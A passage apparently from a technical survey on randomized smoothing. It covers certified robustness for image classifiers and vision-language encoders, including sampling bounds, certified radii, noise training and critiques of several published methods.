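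Let z be the clean image feature, t_y the vector of the best caption and t_k that of a competitor, all of length 1. Their similarities to the image are a_y = z·t_y and a_k = z·t_k, and the similarity between the two captions is ρ = t_y·t_k. The ranking of the two captions flips when the image feature crosses the hyperplane on which both similarities are equal, which is perpendicular to t_y − t_k. The closest point to z on this boundary, in terms of angle, lies along the projection of z onto the hyperplane. Its cosine with z equals the length of the projection:

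γ = √( 1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ)) ).

As long as the cosine between the altered feature and z stays above γ, caption y remains ahead of caption k. With many competitors, the largest γ is the one that counts. Setting the certified cosine equal to γ and solving for r gives the certified radius

R = σ( Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2) ).

Since ‖t_y − t_k‖² = 2(1 − ρ), the fraction under the square root is the squared ratio of the margin to the norm of the difference between the two class vectors. The head therefore affects this bound through M/v, as it does in the floor M/(Lv), except that the margin here is the clean one.

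Suppose the best caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the image and the runner-up 0.22, with a similarity of 0.6 between the captions. The margin is 0.08, and

γ = √(1 − 0.0064/0.8) = √0.992 ≈ 0.996.

The feature vector may turn by only about 5 degrees, so any positive radius requires a mean cosine above 0.996 between the clean and noisy features. The encoder with a mean cosine of 0.90 has a feature guarantee up to a length of 0.24 but no retrieval guarantee. A mean cosine of 0.999 gives a radius of only 0.10 at σ = 0.25.

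Better separated classes allow much more movement. If the top class has a similarity of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.1, and the similarity between the two class vectors is 0.1, then γ is 0.80. A mean cosine of 0.90 now certifies the prediction up to a length of 0.09.

The threshold γ is exact when a feature moves straight towards the boundary but pessimistic when it moves parallel to the boundary, as with the sideways movement in Encoder 1.

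Another theorem in *Feature-Space Smoothing* covers tasks where the output is a vector with a target t. If the certified cosine is γ and the clean output has similarity a to the target, then the similarity after the attack is at least

γa − √( (1 − γ²)(1 − a²) ).

This is the cosine of the sum of two angles: the angle between the clean output and the target, and the angle by which the attack turns the output. With γ = 0.79 and a = 0.9, the similarity stays above 0.44. With a = 0.30, a typical value for a matching caption in the example above, the lower limit is −0.35, which gives almost no information about the match. The theorem also requires an output that can be written as a normalised vector. Models that write free text one word at a time do not meet this requirement, so their certificate covers the image features but not the text.

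### Comparison with counting votes

One can also certify the same retrieval decision by running the head on the feature vector of every noisy copy, counting the votes and using σΦ⁻¹(p_A) as the radius. This certifies a different classifier from feature smoothing, which averages the feature vectors first and applies the head once.

The mean cosine already implies something about the votes. A noisy copy votes for caption y whenever its cosine with z is above γ. If the mean cosine is c, the average shortfall from 1 is 1 − c, and Markov's inequality says that at most a share (1 − c)/(1 − γ) of the copies can have a shortfall of 1 − γ or more. So

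p_A ≥ 1 − (1 − c)/(1 − γ).

In the caption example with c = 0.999, this gives p_A ≥ 0.75. At σ = 0.25, the vote certificate is at least 0.17, compared with 0.10 from the score. The measured p_A may be much higher, because copies whose features move parallel to the boundary also vote for y.

The order can reverse when the threshold is low. With γ = 0.5 and c = 0.90, the score certifies a radius of 0.24, while Markov's inequality guarantees only p_A ≥ 0.8, which gives a radius of 0.21. Neither certificate is always larger, but counting votes has the advantage of measuring the decision itself.

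On ImageNet classification, *Feature-Space Smoothing* reports similar certified accuracy for the two methods. The comparison slightly favours the score, because its radius is calculated from the sampled average without allowing for sampling error, whereas the vote certificate uses a lower confidence bound on p_A. The difference matters most when γ is close to 1. In the caption example, S must be above 0.998, but the allowance for sampling error with 10,000 samples is 0.019, so even an observed average of 1 could not establish that S is high enough.

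A practical advantage of the score is that measuring it once for an image is enough to certify any number of cosine-based heads, by computing γ for each without running the encoder again. Vote counting requires a new count for each head, and when the head is a large language model, each vote also requires running that model.

### A Lipschitz constant for the averaged features

Few-shot classifiers learn each class from a handful of labelled examples, often by averaging the examples' feature vectors into a prototype and assigning a new input to the nearest prototype. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, extended randomized smoothing to such models. They prove that if every feature vector has length 1, the averaged features ĥ have a Lipschitz constant of at most

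√(2/(πσ²)) ≈ 0.80/σ.

This follows from the plain smoothing bound, which limits the slope of an averaged quantity to 0.40/σ when its range has width 1. The component of the features along any fixed direction lies between −1 and 1, a range of width 2, so the slope of its average is at most 0.80/σ. This limit holds for every direction in feature space and therefore for the whole vector.

*RetrievalGuard* (2022), which uses smoothed features to certify searches for the most similar image, gives an example showing that such a bound is tight. Its one-dimensional encoder returns one value for negative inputs and the opposite value for positive inputs. The smoothed feature is steepest at zero, where its slope equals the bound.

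The certified radius is the distance from the averaged feature vector to the boundary between the two nearest prototypes, divided by the Lipschitz constant of the smoothed encoder. At σ = 0.25 the constant is 3.19, so a distance of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.09. If the prototypes have length 1, every boundary passes through the origin and no averaged feature vector can be more than 1 away from it. The radius then never exceeds 1.25σ, which is also the ceiling for the plain bound on class probabilities.

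The theorem with the score S has no such ceiling and also gives a stronger guarantee at moderate distances. With σ = 0.25 and a mean cosine of 0.90, the Lipschitz constant guarantees a dot product with the clean feature of at least 0.90 − 3.19r for a perturbation of length r. This bound falls to 0.5 at r = 0.13, about half of the 0.24 that the score certifies. The two bounds for class probabilities differ for the same reason. The Lipschitz bound, however, applies to any pair of inputs and requires no reference feature.

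Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, use the theorem against a different attack, in which the attacker alters some of the labelled example images but not the test image. Their classifier compares the test image with the example images and the text of each class name. For each class, it discards the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest.

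In the basic version, the attacker may replace a given number of examples with anything. The smoothed version also limits each altered image to an l2 distance r from the original, so its averaged features move by at most 0.80r/σ, and no distance in the classifier can change by more than that. Lai and colleagues then try every choice of altered images and check whether the predicted class still wins in the worst case. On Tiered-ImageNet, a few-shot version of ImageNet, a variant that removes noise with a diffusion model before encoding reached 48% certified accuracy with seven altered examples. The earlier methods certified nothing there, but their guarantees must hold for arbitrary changes to the altered images, which is harder. The result certifies the prediction against altered examples and does not give a certified radius around the test image.

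### Adding the noise to the features

*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) adds noise to the features instead of the input. The encoder runs once on the clean image, and the head, which here includes the later layers of the network, runs on noisy copies of the features. The usual formula then gives a certified radius R_z in feature space. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, an input perturbation shorter than R_z/L moves the features by less than R_z, so R_z/L is a certified radius for the input. Within this radius, the feature movement is bounded and the smoothed prediction stays the same, but both guarantees depend on a proved value of L.

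Zeng and colleagues build the encoder from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Orthogonal convolutions preserve the length of every vector, and the activation function, GroupSort, only sorts values within small groups. Each skip connection takes a weighted average of a block's input and output.

The encoder never increases distances, but it can shrink them. For example, GroupSort maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1), so two different inputs can have the same features. The certificate remains valid, but the true radius can be larger than R_z. Zeng and colleagues instead describe the encoder as preserving distances and the two radii as identical.

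The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, replacing a growing share of its skip connections with orthogonal versions and adding the noise after them. The first row of the table is ordinary smoothing of the input, and the last three columns are for σ = 0.5.

| Share of orthogonal skip connections | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | ACR | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
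| 0 of 18 | 93.2% | 68.2% | 0.564 | 12.7 |
| 5 of 18 | 91.3% | 68.1% | 0.561 | 9.6 |
| 9 of 18 | 86.9% | 66.7% | 0.533 | 7.8 |
| 13 of 18 | 79.4% | 62.1% | 0.485 | 5.8 |

A deeper split saves time because fewer layers process the noisy copies. It also restricts more of the network to a Lipschitz constant of 1. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this limits what the encoder can express and makes it harder to train. Replacing up to half of the connections reduced the ACR only slightly. On ImageNet, replacing 16 of 34 connections cut the time per image from 88 to 48 seconds at σ = 0.5 and reduced the ACR from 1.17 to 1.06.

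Choosing a larger L would not help. Zeng and colleagues note that an encoder with constant L is equivalent to multiplying the input by L and then applying an encoder with constant 1. A larger L spreads the features out, but dividing by L cancels the gain.

### Converting a feature radius for each image

Dividing by L uses one constant for all inputs. Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, instead bound how far the features can move near one particular image. Their setting is a cloud service that hosts a pretrained encoder, while a client trains a small classifier on the features. The client cannot inspect the encoder. It certifies its own classifier in feature space, with or without noise, and sends the image and the resulting radius R_F to the service. The service converts R_F into an input radius by binary search:

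1. Start with a range of possible radii from 0 to 10 and take the midpoint ρ.
2. For each feature, compute a limit on how far it can rise or fall when the input moves by at most ρ. Qu and colleagues use CROWN, a method that encloses each output of a network between two linear functions of the input.
3. Take the larger limit for each feature, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. The feature vector cannot move further than this.
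4. If the result is below R_F, continue with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half.
5. Stop when the range is narrower than 0.001 and return its lower end.

The returned radius is either 0 or has passed the check in step 4, so it is valid even when the CROWN bounds are loose.

Step 3 can be very loose because it assumes that one perturbation moves every feature by its maximum at the same time. Consider an encoder that returns its input unchanged and has 512 features. A perturbation of length ρ can move any single feature by ρ, so the bound on the whole vector is ρ√512, or about 23ρ, but the vector can move only by ρ. The converted radius is therefore about 23 times too small, even though CROWN's bound on each feature is exact. Dividing by the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which is 1, would avoid this loss.

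Qu and colleagues therefore also train the encoder for low sensitivity by adding the product of its layer norms, weighted by λ, to the training loss. They pretrained encoders without labels on Tiny-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. Each row of the table gives the ACR of a smoothed classifier on three other image datasets. MoCo is a standard method for training without labels, RoCL is an adversarial training method, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

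| Encoder training | Where the noise goes | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | Input | 0.157 | 0.226 | 0.134 |
| MoCo | Features, then conversion | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| RoCL | Features, then conversion | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| MoCo with norm penalty | Features, then conversion | 0.171 | 0.275 | 0.143 |

With the ordinary MoCo encoder, converting a feature radius to an input radius certified far less than adding noise to the input, although the training method was the same. The conversion can use only the encoder stability that CROWN can prove, whereas input noise requires no proof about the encoder. Adversarial training barely helped, perhaps because it makes attacks harder to find without making the layer-by-layer bounds much smaller.

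The norm penalty raised the ACR by a factor of 8 to 25. With the penalty, conversion did slightly better than input noise did on the unpenalised encoder, but since the encoders differ, this does not show that conversion is the better certificate. Conversion's clearer benefit is that the client sends two queries per test image instead of 100,000, and the service needs about 1 second instead of 73.

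As λ increased, the ACR rose and then fell, while accuracy on unaltered images declined. The constant encoder gives reason to expect this, because a strong enough penalty removes the differences between classes along with the sensitivity.

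## How finite sampling shrinks the reported radius

In practice, a lower confidence bound replaces the unknown p_A in σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the reported radius is almost always smaller than the exact one.

### The certification algorithm

Cohen and colleagues certify an input in four steps.

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
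3. From this count, compute a value that the class's probability exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this confidence bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound for proportions, published in 1934. If the class wins k of n votes, the bound is the probability p at which k or more votes would occur 0.1% of the time. For any smaller p, such a high count would be rarer. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is 0.9890, which gives a radius of 2.29σ instead of the 2.33σ given by the observed share of 0.99.

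The second step needs fresh samples because the class that wins a small sample often does so partly by luck, so its share of that sample tends to be too high. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm because the algorithm nearly always abstains. A class that isn't the true top class has a probability of at most one half, so its bound exceeds one half at most 0.1% of the time. The algorithm also abstains when the true top class has only a narrow majority, since the observed share must be above about 50.5% with 100,000 samples, or about 55% with 1,000.

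This guarantee holds for each input separately, even an unusual image, because the 0.1% risk comes from the random noise and not from the choice of input. Across 10,000 test images, the algorithm may return up to ten false radii on average. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects certified accuracy for such errors. For a reported 49% on 500 images, the corrected accuracy is at least 48.0% with 99.9% confidence.

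Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer samples. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 samples and 110 seconds to certify an image. The prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which can leave the top class with barely more than half of the votes. The procedure will then often abstain even though the exact smoothed classifier has not changed its answer.

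### The ceiling when every sample agrees

Suppose that all n noisy copies receive the same class. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then the solution of pⁿ = 0.001, which is p = 0.001^(1/n), and the largest radius that the algorithm can report is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

This gives a maximum radius of 2.46σ for 1,000 samples, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 3.81σ for 100,000. Cohen and colleagues write that a radius of 4σ requires about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ requires about 24 million.

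The ceiling explains the sudden drops in published curves of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy of 25% at radius 0.75 and 0% at radius 1.0. With 100,000 samples, no image can receive a radius above 0.95 at that noise level, regardless of the base model.

A stricter confidence level requires far fewer additional samples than a larger radius does. With 100,000 samples, reducing the risk of error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling on the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the confidence level.

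### Why reliable base models lose the most

The table shows the radius that the algorithm reports when the observed share of votes is as close as possible to the true p_A.

| True p_A | Exact radius | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.11σ | 1.23σ | 1.26σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 1.98σ | 2.21σ | 2.29σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 2.36σ | 2.82σ | 3.00σ |
| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 2.46σ | 3.11σ | 3.49σ |
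| 1 | unlimited | 2.46σ | 3.20σ | 3.81σ |

The loss in radius grows with p_A even though the estimate of p_A becomes more precise. With 100,000 samples, the standard error of the vote share is 0.00095 at p_A = 0.9 and 0.0001 at p_A = 0.999. But Φ⁻¹ is about 50 times as steep at 0.999 as at 0.9, so one standard error changes the radius by 0.030σ at 0.999, compared with 0.005σ at 0.9.

Small samples understate the differences between good encoders. If one encoder gives an image a p_A of 0.999 and another gives it 0.9999, their exact radii differ by 0.63σ. With 1,000 samples, the reported radii differ by only 0.10σ. But 1,000 samples, a hundredth of the usual number, certify 87% of the exact radius for an image with p_A = 0.90.

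### How the base model's slope affects sampling error

The variance of a vote depends only on p_A. It equals p_A(1 − p_A), however gradually the base model's scores change. Averaging the scores themselves can reduce the variance, and the Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits it. For a differentiable score h with Lipschitz constant L,

Var h(x + ε) ≤ σ² E‖∇h(x + ε)‖² ≤ σ²L².

For a linear score, both inequalities are equalities. With L = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the score is at most 0.25. The last expression is useless for most deep networks because it gives a limit above 0.5, and a score between 0 and 1 can never have a standard deviation that large. For example, the LiResNet with an estimated constant of 4.8 would have a limit of 2.4 at σ = 0.5. The middle expression is more informative because it averages the squared slope over the noisy copies, so a few steep regions add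 little if the noise rarely reaches them.

Turning scores into votes can eliminate the advantage of low-variance scores. If a class's score is 0.49 on half of the noisy copies and 0.51 on the other half, its standard deviation is 0.01. Replacing each score with a vote, 1 if the score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, raises the standard deviation to 0.5.

Low variance enlarges the certified radius only if the confidence bound takes it into account. Clopper–Pearson applies only to votes, and Hoeffding's inequality, the usual bound for scores, ignores the observed variance. Delattre and colleagues, in the paper that combines a Lipschitz constant with noise, therefore use the empirical Bernstein bound. For n scores between 0 and 1 with sample variance S, and a risk of α, the true mean is below the observed mean by at most

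√(2S ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

With 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, the Bernstein bound's allowance for sampling error is 0.021 when the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.012 at 0.25 and 0.006 at 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.019 in every case. The second term of the Bernstein bound remains even if the variance is zero, so with 100,000 samples the largest possible radius is 3.57σ, compared with 3.81σ for unanimous votes under Clopper–Pearson. The Bernstein bound therefore helps with soft scores of low variance but not with inputs where all the votes agree.

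### Choosing the output map for each image

Before averaging, a map must turn the network's raw scores into class probabilities. Hardmax gives the top class 1 and the others 0, so averaging is the same as voting. It produces the largest margins, but the variance can be high. Softmax gives every class a positive probability, which lowers both the variance and the margins. Sparsemax lies between the two and gives the weakest classes zero probability. Dividing the raw scores by a small number, called the temperature, moves softmax and sparsemax towards hardmax.

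Delattre and colleagues choose the map separately for each image. They use a first sample of noisy copies to estimate the radius for each of the three maps at 50 temperatures. They keep the best combination and compute the certificate from fresh samples, so that the choice does not bias the estimate.

They tested this on a system by Carlini and colleagues, which removes the noise with a diffusion model and then classifies the image with a vision transformer. They left both networks unchanged. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 samples and the best of three noise levels at each radius.

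| Radius | Votes with Clopper–Pearson | Tuned map with empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.72% | 88.49% |
| 0.25 | 74.41% | 76.21% |
| 0.5 | 58.25% | 60.22% |
| 0.75 | 40.96% | 43.76% |
| 1.0 | 29.91% | 32.35% |

The extra computation was negligible, increasing the time per image from 7.10 to 7.11 seconds. On ImageNet, with 10,000 samples, the gains ranged from 0 to 2.3 percentage points. The gains could be much larger at a fixed noise level. For example, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 33.08% to 43.19%.

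Smaller sampling error can explain only a little of this improvement. At σ = 0.5, accuracy at radius 0 rose from 74.11% to 79.79%. With 100,000 votes, the allowance for sampling error near one half is 0.005, so removing it would help only images with p_A between 0.500 and 0.505. The new method also replaces the baseline's short radius formula with the full one, which can certify images whose top class has less than half of the total. The full formula's advantage grows with σ, which fits the larger gains at σ = 1.0.

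The guarantee holds per input, but it covers only the smoothed classifier that uses the map chosen for the original image. The procedure might choose a different map for an altered image, and the certificate does not cover that case. The printed algorithm also allows a risk of α for each class's bound instead of for all the bounds together, so the overall confidence may be below the stated 99.9%.

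### Grouping the classes

The full radius formula needs a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every competitor, since any of them might be the true runner-up. The Bonferroni correction, a standard way to keep the total risk at α, divides α by the number of bounds. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and α = 0.001, each bound has a risk of one in a million. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the correction lowers the largest possible radius from 3.20σ to 2.99σ.

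In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre and colleagues reduce the number of bounds by grouping classes. A first sample of 100 copies identifies the top class and the runner-up, and the remaining classes form a third group. If that group has more votes than the runner-up, the algorithm removes classes from it and treats them individually. An upper bound on a group's total probability also bounds the probability of each class in it, so the certificate stays valid for each input.

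The method typically needed three to five bounds on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5. With four bounds, the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify is 3.15σ, which recovers most of the loss. Delattre and colleagues report that the method combines the strengths of the Bonferroni and Clopper–Pearson certificates across radii without extra network runs.

They also argue that splitting the error probability α equally between the top class and the runner-up is invalid. This objection seems to apply only if the same samples also select the top class. If an earlier sample selected it, the true runner-up is a fixed but unknown class. Its upper bound fails with probability at most α/2, and the highest upper bound among the competitors is at least as large as that one. Splitting α in two should then be enough, which gives a ceiling of 3.17σ.

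### Averaging several networks

Ensembles reduce a different variance. Horváth and colleagues proposed in 2022 to use an ensemble of several networks as the base model. If k networks have margins with the same variance s² under noise, and the correlation between any two is ρ, their average has variance

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Suppose each margin is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A single network then has p_A = 0.84 and an exact radius of 1.0σ. Averaging ten such networks with ρ = 0.5 lowers the standard deviation to 0.74, which raises p_A to 0.91 and the radius to 1.35σ. This gain would remain with unlimited samples, because the ensemble is a more reliable base model. The certificate is the ordinary one and holds for each input.

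Each noisy copy has to pass through all k networks, so Horváth and colleagues added an adaptive procedure that tests only whether an image reaches a chosen radius. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues compared the ensemble with a single network and several faster methods. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, the ensemble took almost the same time per image as the single network and raised certified accuracy from 41.4% to 48.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.4% to 50.1% on ImageNet.

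### Stopping early and predicting the votes

The remaining methods in the comparison aim mainly at speed. All but the last row use networks trained with noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Seconds per image | ImageNet accuracy | Seconds per image | Proved guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 41.4% | 9.8 | 45.4% | 123.5 | Per input |
| Confidence sequence | 40.9% | 1.2 | 45.6% | 24.9 | Per input |
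| Learned vote predictor | 48.1% | 0.4 | 48.1% | 6.2 | None |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 81.1% | 0.7 | 58.2% | 10.8 | None for the base model's p_A |

Voráček applied confidence sequences to smoothing in 2024. A confidence sequence is a bound that remains valid however often one checks it during sampling, so the program can stop as soon as the answer is clear. Repeated Clopper–Pearson bounds would not be valid for this, because every check adds another chance of error. Certification with the confidence sequence was about eight times as fast as with ordinary sampling on CIFAR-10 and five times as fast on ImageNet, with nearly the same certified accuracy.

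Bhardwaj and colleagues' learned predictor is a second network that estimates the vote counts without sampling at certification time. Lin and colleagues note that it has no formal guarantee and that generating its training data takes 180 to 190 hours. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 6.7 percentage points higher than that of ordinary sampling. If both results use the same base model, this gap is suspicious, because predicting the votes correctly should give about the same result as counting them.

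### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues avoid noisy runs altogether. Their method works as follows.

1. Run the clean image through the encoder once and compute the Jacobian of the features.
2. Treat the encoder as linear around the image. Gaussian noise on the input then produces approximately Gaussian class scores, whose spread follows from the Jacobian, the weights of the head and an estimate of the uncertainty in those weights.
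3. Replace the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. A formula called the Laplace bridge supplies its parameters.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from this distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and put the Clopper–Pearson bound on that share into σΦ⁻¹.

Drawing from the Dirichlet distribution takes far less computation than running a network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the time per CIFAR-10 image for one small network fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4.

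The proof of the certified radius needs a bound on the base model's own p_A. The confidence bound in step 4 applies to the Dirichlet distribution instead, although Lin and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee. Their theorem limits the error of step 3 when the spread of the scores is small, but they do not compute the constant in that limit, and the theorem does not cover the linear approximation in step 2. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28, and a deep network is unlikely to remain linear over that distance.

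The error can be large, as the paper's own results show. For a network trained without noise, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 gave 8.4% accuracy at radius 0, while Laplace-bridged smoothing reported 85.4%. On at least 77% of the images, the new method therefore assigned the correct class a probability above one half that direct sampling did not confirm. On ImageNet, ordinary sampling gave 0.4% and Laplace-bridged smoothing reported 67.0%. The reported radii therefore cannot be certificates for that network's smoothed classifier, either for each input or on average.

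A fast surrogate could still have a guarantee on average over inputs. If none of its radii exceeds the exact radius on 1,000 randomly chosen images, then by the formula for unanimous votes, it overestimates the radius on at most 0.69% of images from that source, with 99.9% confidence. Ordinary sampling gives a stronger guarantee, because its risk of overestimating the radius is at most 0.1% on every image. The average guarantee also would not cover images that an attacker selects or alters, since the attacker can look for those on which the surrogate is wrong.

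## Experiments on training and noise level

Randomized smoothing can certify any base model, but it certifies almost nothing for an ordinary image classifier. Lin and colleagues compared training with and without Gaussian noise, using a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. They certified the networks at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples per image.

| Data set | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
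|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Without noise | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | With noise | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet | Without noise | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | With noise | 56.5% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained without noise did worse than random guessing, which is possible because an abstention counts as an error. Cohen and colleagues explain this result by noting that, in high dimensions, moderately noisy images have practically no overlap with clean ones. A network trained only on clean images was therefore not trained on anything like the noisy copies it has to classify.

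Noise training adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training image and keeps the label. Delattre and colleagues estimated Lipschitz constants and found that this training also makes the network less sensitive to changes in its input.

### Why noise training raises the top-class probability

The ideal training objective would be the logarithm of the share of noisy copies that the base model classifies correctly. Each copy counts as either 1 or 0, so gradient descent can't optimise this share directly. Cohen and colleagues replace each 1 or 0 with the softmax score of the correct class. The logarithm of the average score is never smaller than the average of the scores' logarithms, which is the negative of the usual training loss on noisy images. Minimising that loss therefore raises a lower bound on an approximation of the ideal objective.

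The bound can be loose. If the correct class scores 0.9 on half of the noisy copies and 0.1 on the other half, the logarithm of the average is −0.69, while the average of the logarithms is −1.20. The usual loss penalizes a few badly misclassified copies more than necessary, since the smoothed classifier is correct as long as most copies are classified correctly.

The training noise should also match the smoothing noise. Cohen and colleagues fixed the smoothing noise at σ = 0.5 and got lower certified accuracy when they trained at any other level. Too little training noise seemed to reduce accuracy more than too much.

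On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared noise training, which puts no constraint on the network's weights, with a certified training method by Wong and colleagues. Both methods used the same small residual network. Smoothing gave higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the other method's heavy regularisation, which drives many weights to zero.

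### When noise training does not help

Pal and Sulam (2023) analyse the two-class case in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*. They prove that training with noise is not guaranteed to help without further assumptions about the data, and they characterise distributions for which it does help.

A small example shows how noise training can fail. Suppose class A makes up 80% of a one-dimensional data set, with half of its inputs at −1 and half at 1. Class B makes up the other 20%, all at 0. At σ = 0.7, class A is the more likely source of every noisy value, even 0. The base model with the fewest errors on noisy copies therefore always returns A, and so does its smoothed classifier, which gets every class B input wrong.

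A base model trained on the clean inputs might instead return the class of the nearest training point, with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5. It misclassifies 27% of noisy copies, compared with 20% for the noise-trained model. But the smoothed classifier gets every input right, because class B receives 52% of the votes at 0 and class A receives 78% at −1 and 1.

Noise training failed here because it minimises the total number of misclassified noisy copies, while smoothing needs a correct majority at each input. These two goals agree when the classes are still easy to tell apart under noise. If the base model misclassifies a fraction e of all noisy copies, at most a fraction 2e of inputs can have half or more of their copies misclassified. With e = 0.01, the smoothed classifier is right on at least 98% of inputs.

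### The trade-off between accuracy and radius

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level and certified it at the same level with 100,000 samples. Their ImageNet results, for a ResNet-50 on 500 test images, became the baseline for later work.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
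| σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The paper's summary of these results mistakenly attributes the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5. At that noise level, 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.90. In the detailed results, the 19% is for σ = 1.0, where ordinary accuracy is 44%.

On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 gives higher certified accuracy than σ = 1.0 at every listed radius it can reach. Its accuracy drops to zero at radius 2.0 because the number of samples limits it to smaller radii, so the table doesn't show which noise level would do better there with more samples. The CIFAR-10 results, for a ResNet-110 on the full test set, show a crossover between noise levels that sampling cannot explain.

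| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| σ = 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

The noise levels σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 give the same certified accuracy at radius 1.0. From radius 1.25 on, σ = 1.0 gives higher accuracy, although σ = 0.5 can certify radii up to 1.90. Doubling the noise made the images harder to classify, but it also lowered the minimum p_A for a radius of 1.0 from 0.977 to 0.841, which offset the added difficulty at that radius.

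Differences of two or three percentage points between papers mean little. Two later papers also report results for a noise-trained ResNet-110 certified at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is 51.8% in Lin and colleagues' paper and 54.6% in Jin and colleagues' 2025 paper, compared with 55% here.

### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues combine noise training with adversarial training. For each training image, their method works as follows.

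1. Draw a few noise vectors.
2. Search for a small perturbation that lowers the correct class's average score over all the noisy copies at once.
3. Add the perturbation to the image, and train the base model on the resulting noisy copies with the original label.

Ordinary adversarial training attacks the base model at a single point. An attack on the smoothed classifier must instead find one perturbation that raises the loss on many noisy copies of the image at once. Training on the perturbed copies pushes the smoothed classifier's decision boundary away from the image. The search makes training slow. With four noise vectors and ten attack steps, each image needs 44 forward and backward passes, compared with one for training on noise alone.

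### Maximising the radius directly

MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues, avoids the attack and puts the certified radius into the loss:

loss = −ln p̂_y + λ · max(0, R_max − R̂).

Here p̂_y is the correct class's softmax score, averaged over noisy copies, and R̂ is the radius the full formula gives for the averaged scores. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term, which applies only to images the smoothed classifier classifies correctly and vanishes once the radius reaches R_max. Without this cap, the gradient would grow without limit as the top class's score approached 1, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ goes to infinity there.

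MACER therefore trains the classifier to increase the radius only for images it classifies correctly, and uses just the ordinary classification loss for those it misclassifies.

### Making the noisy copies agree

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, penalise disagreement among the noisy copies of an image. If f(x + ε) is the list of class probabilities for one copy and f̂(x) is the average list, they add

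λ · E[ KL( f̂(x) ‖ f(x + ε) ) ] + η · H( f̂(x) )

to the loss, where λ and η are weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. H is the entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability.

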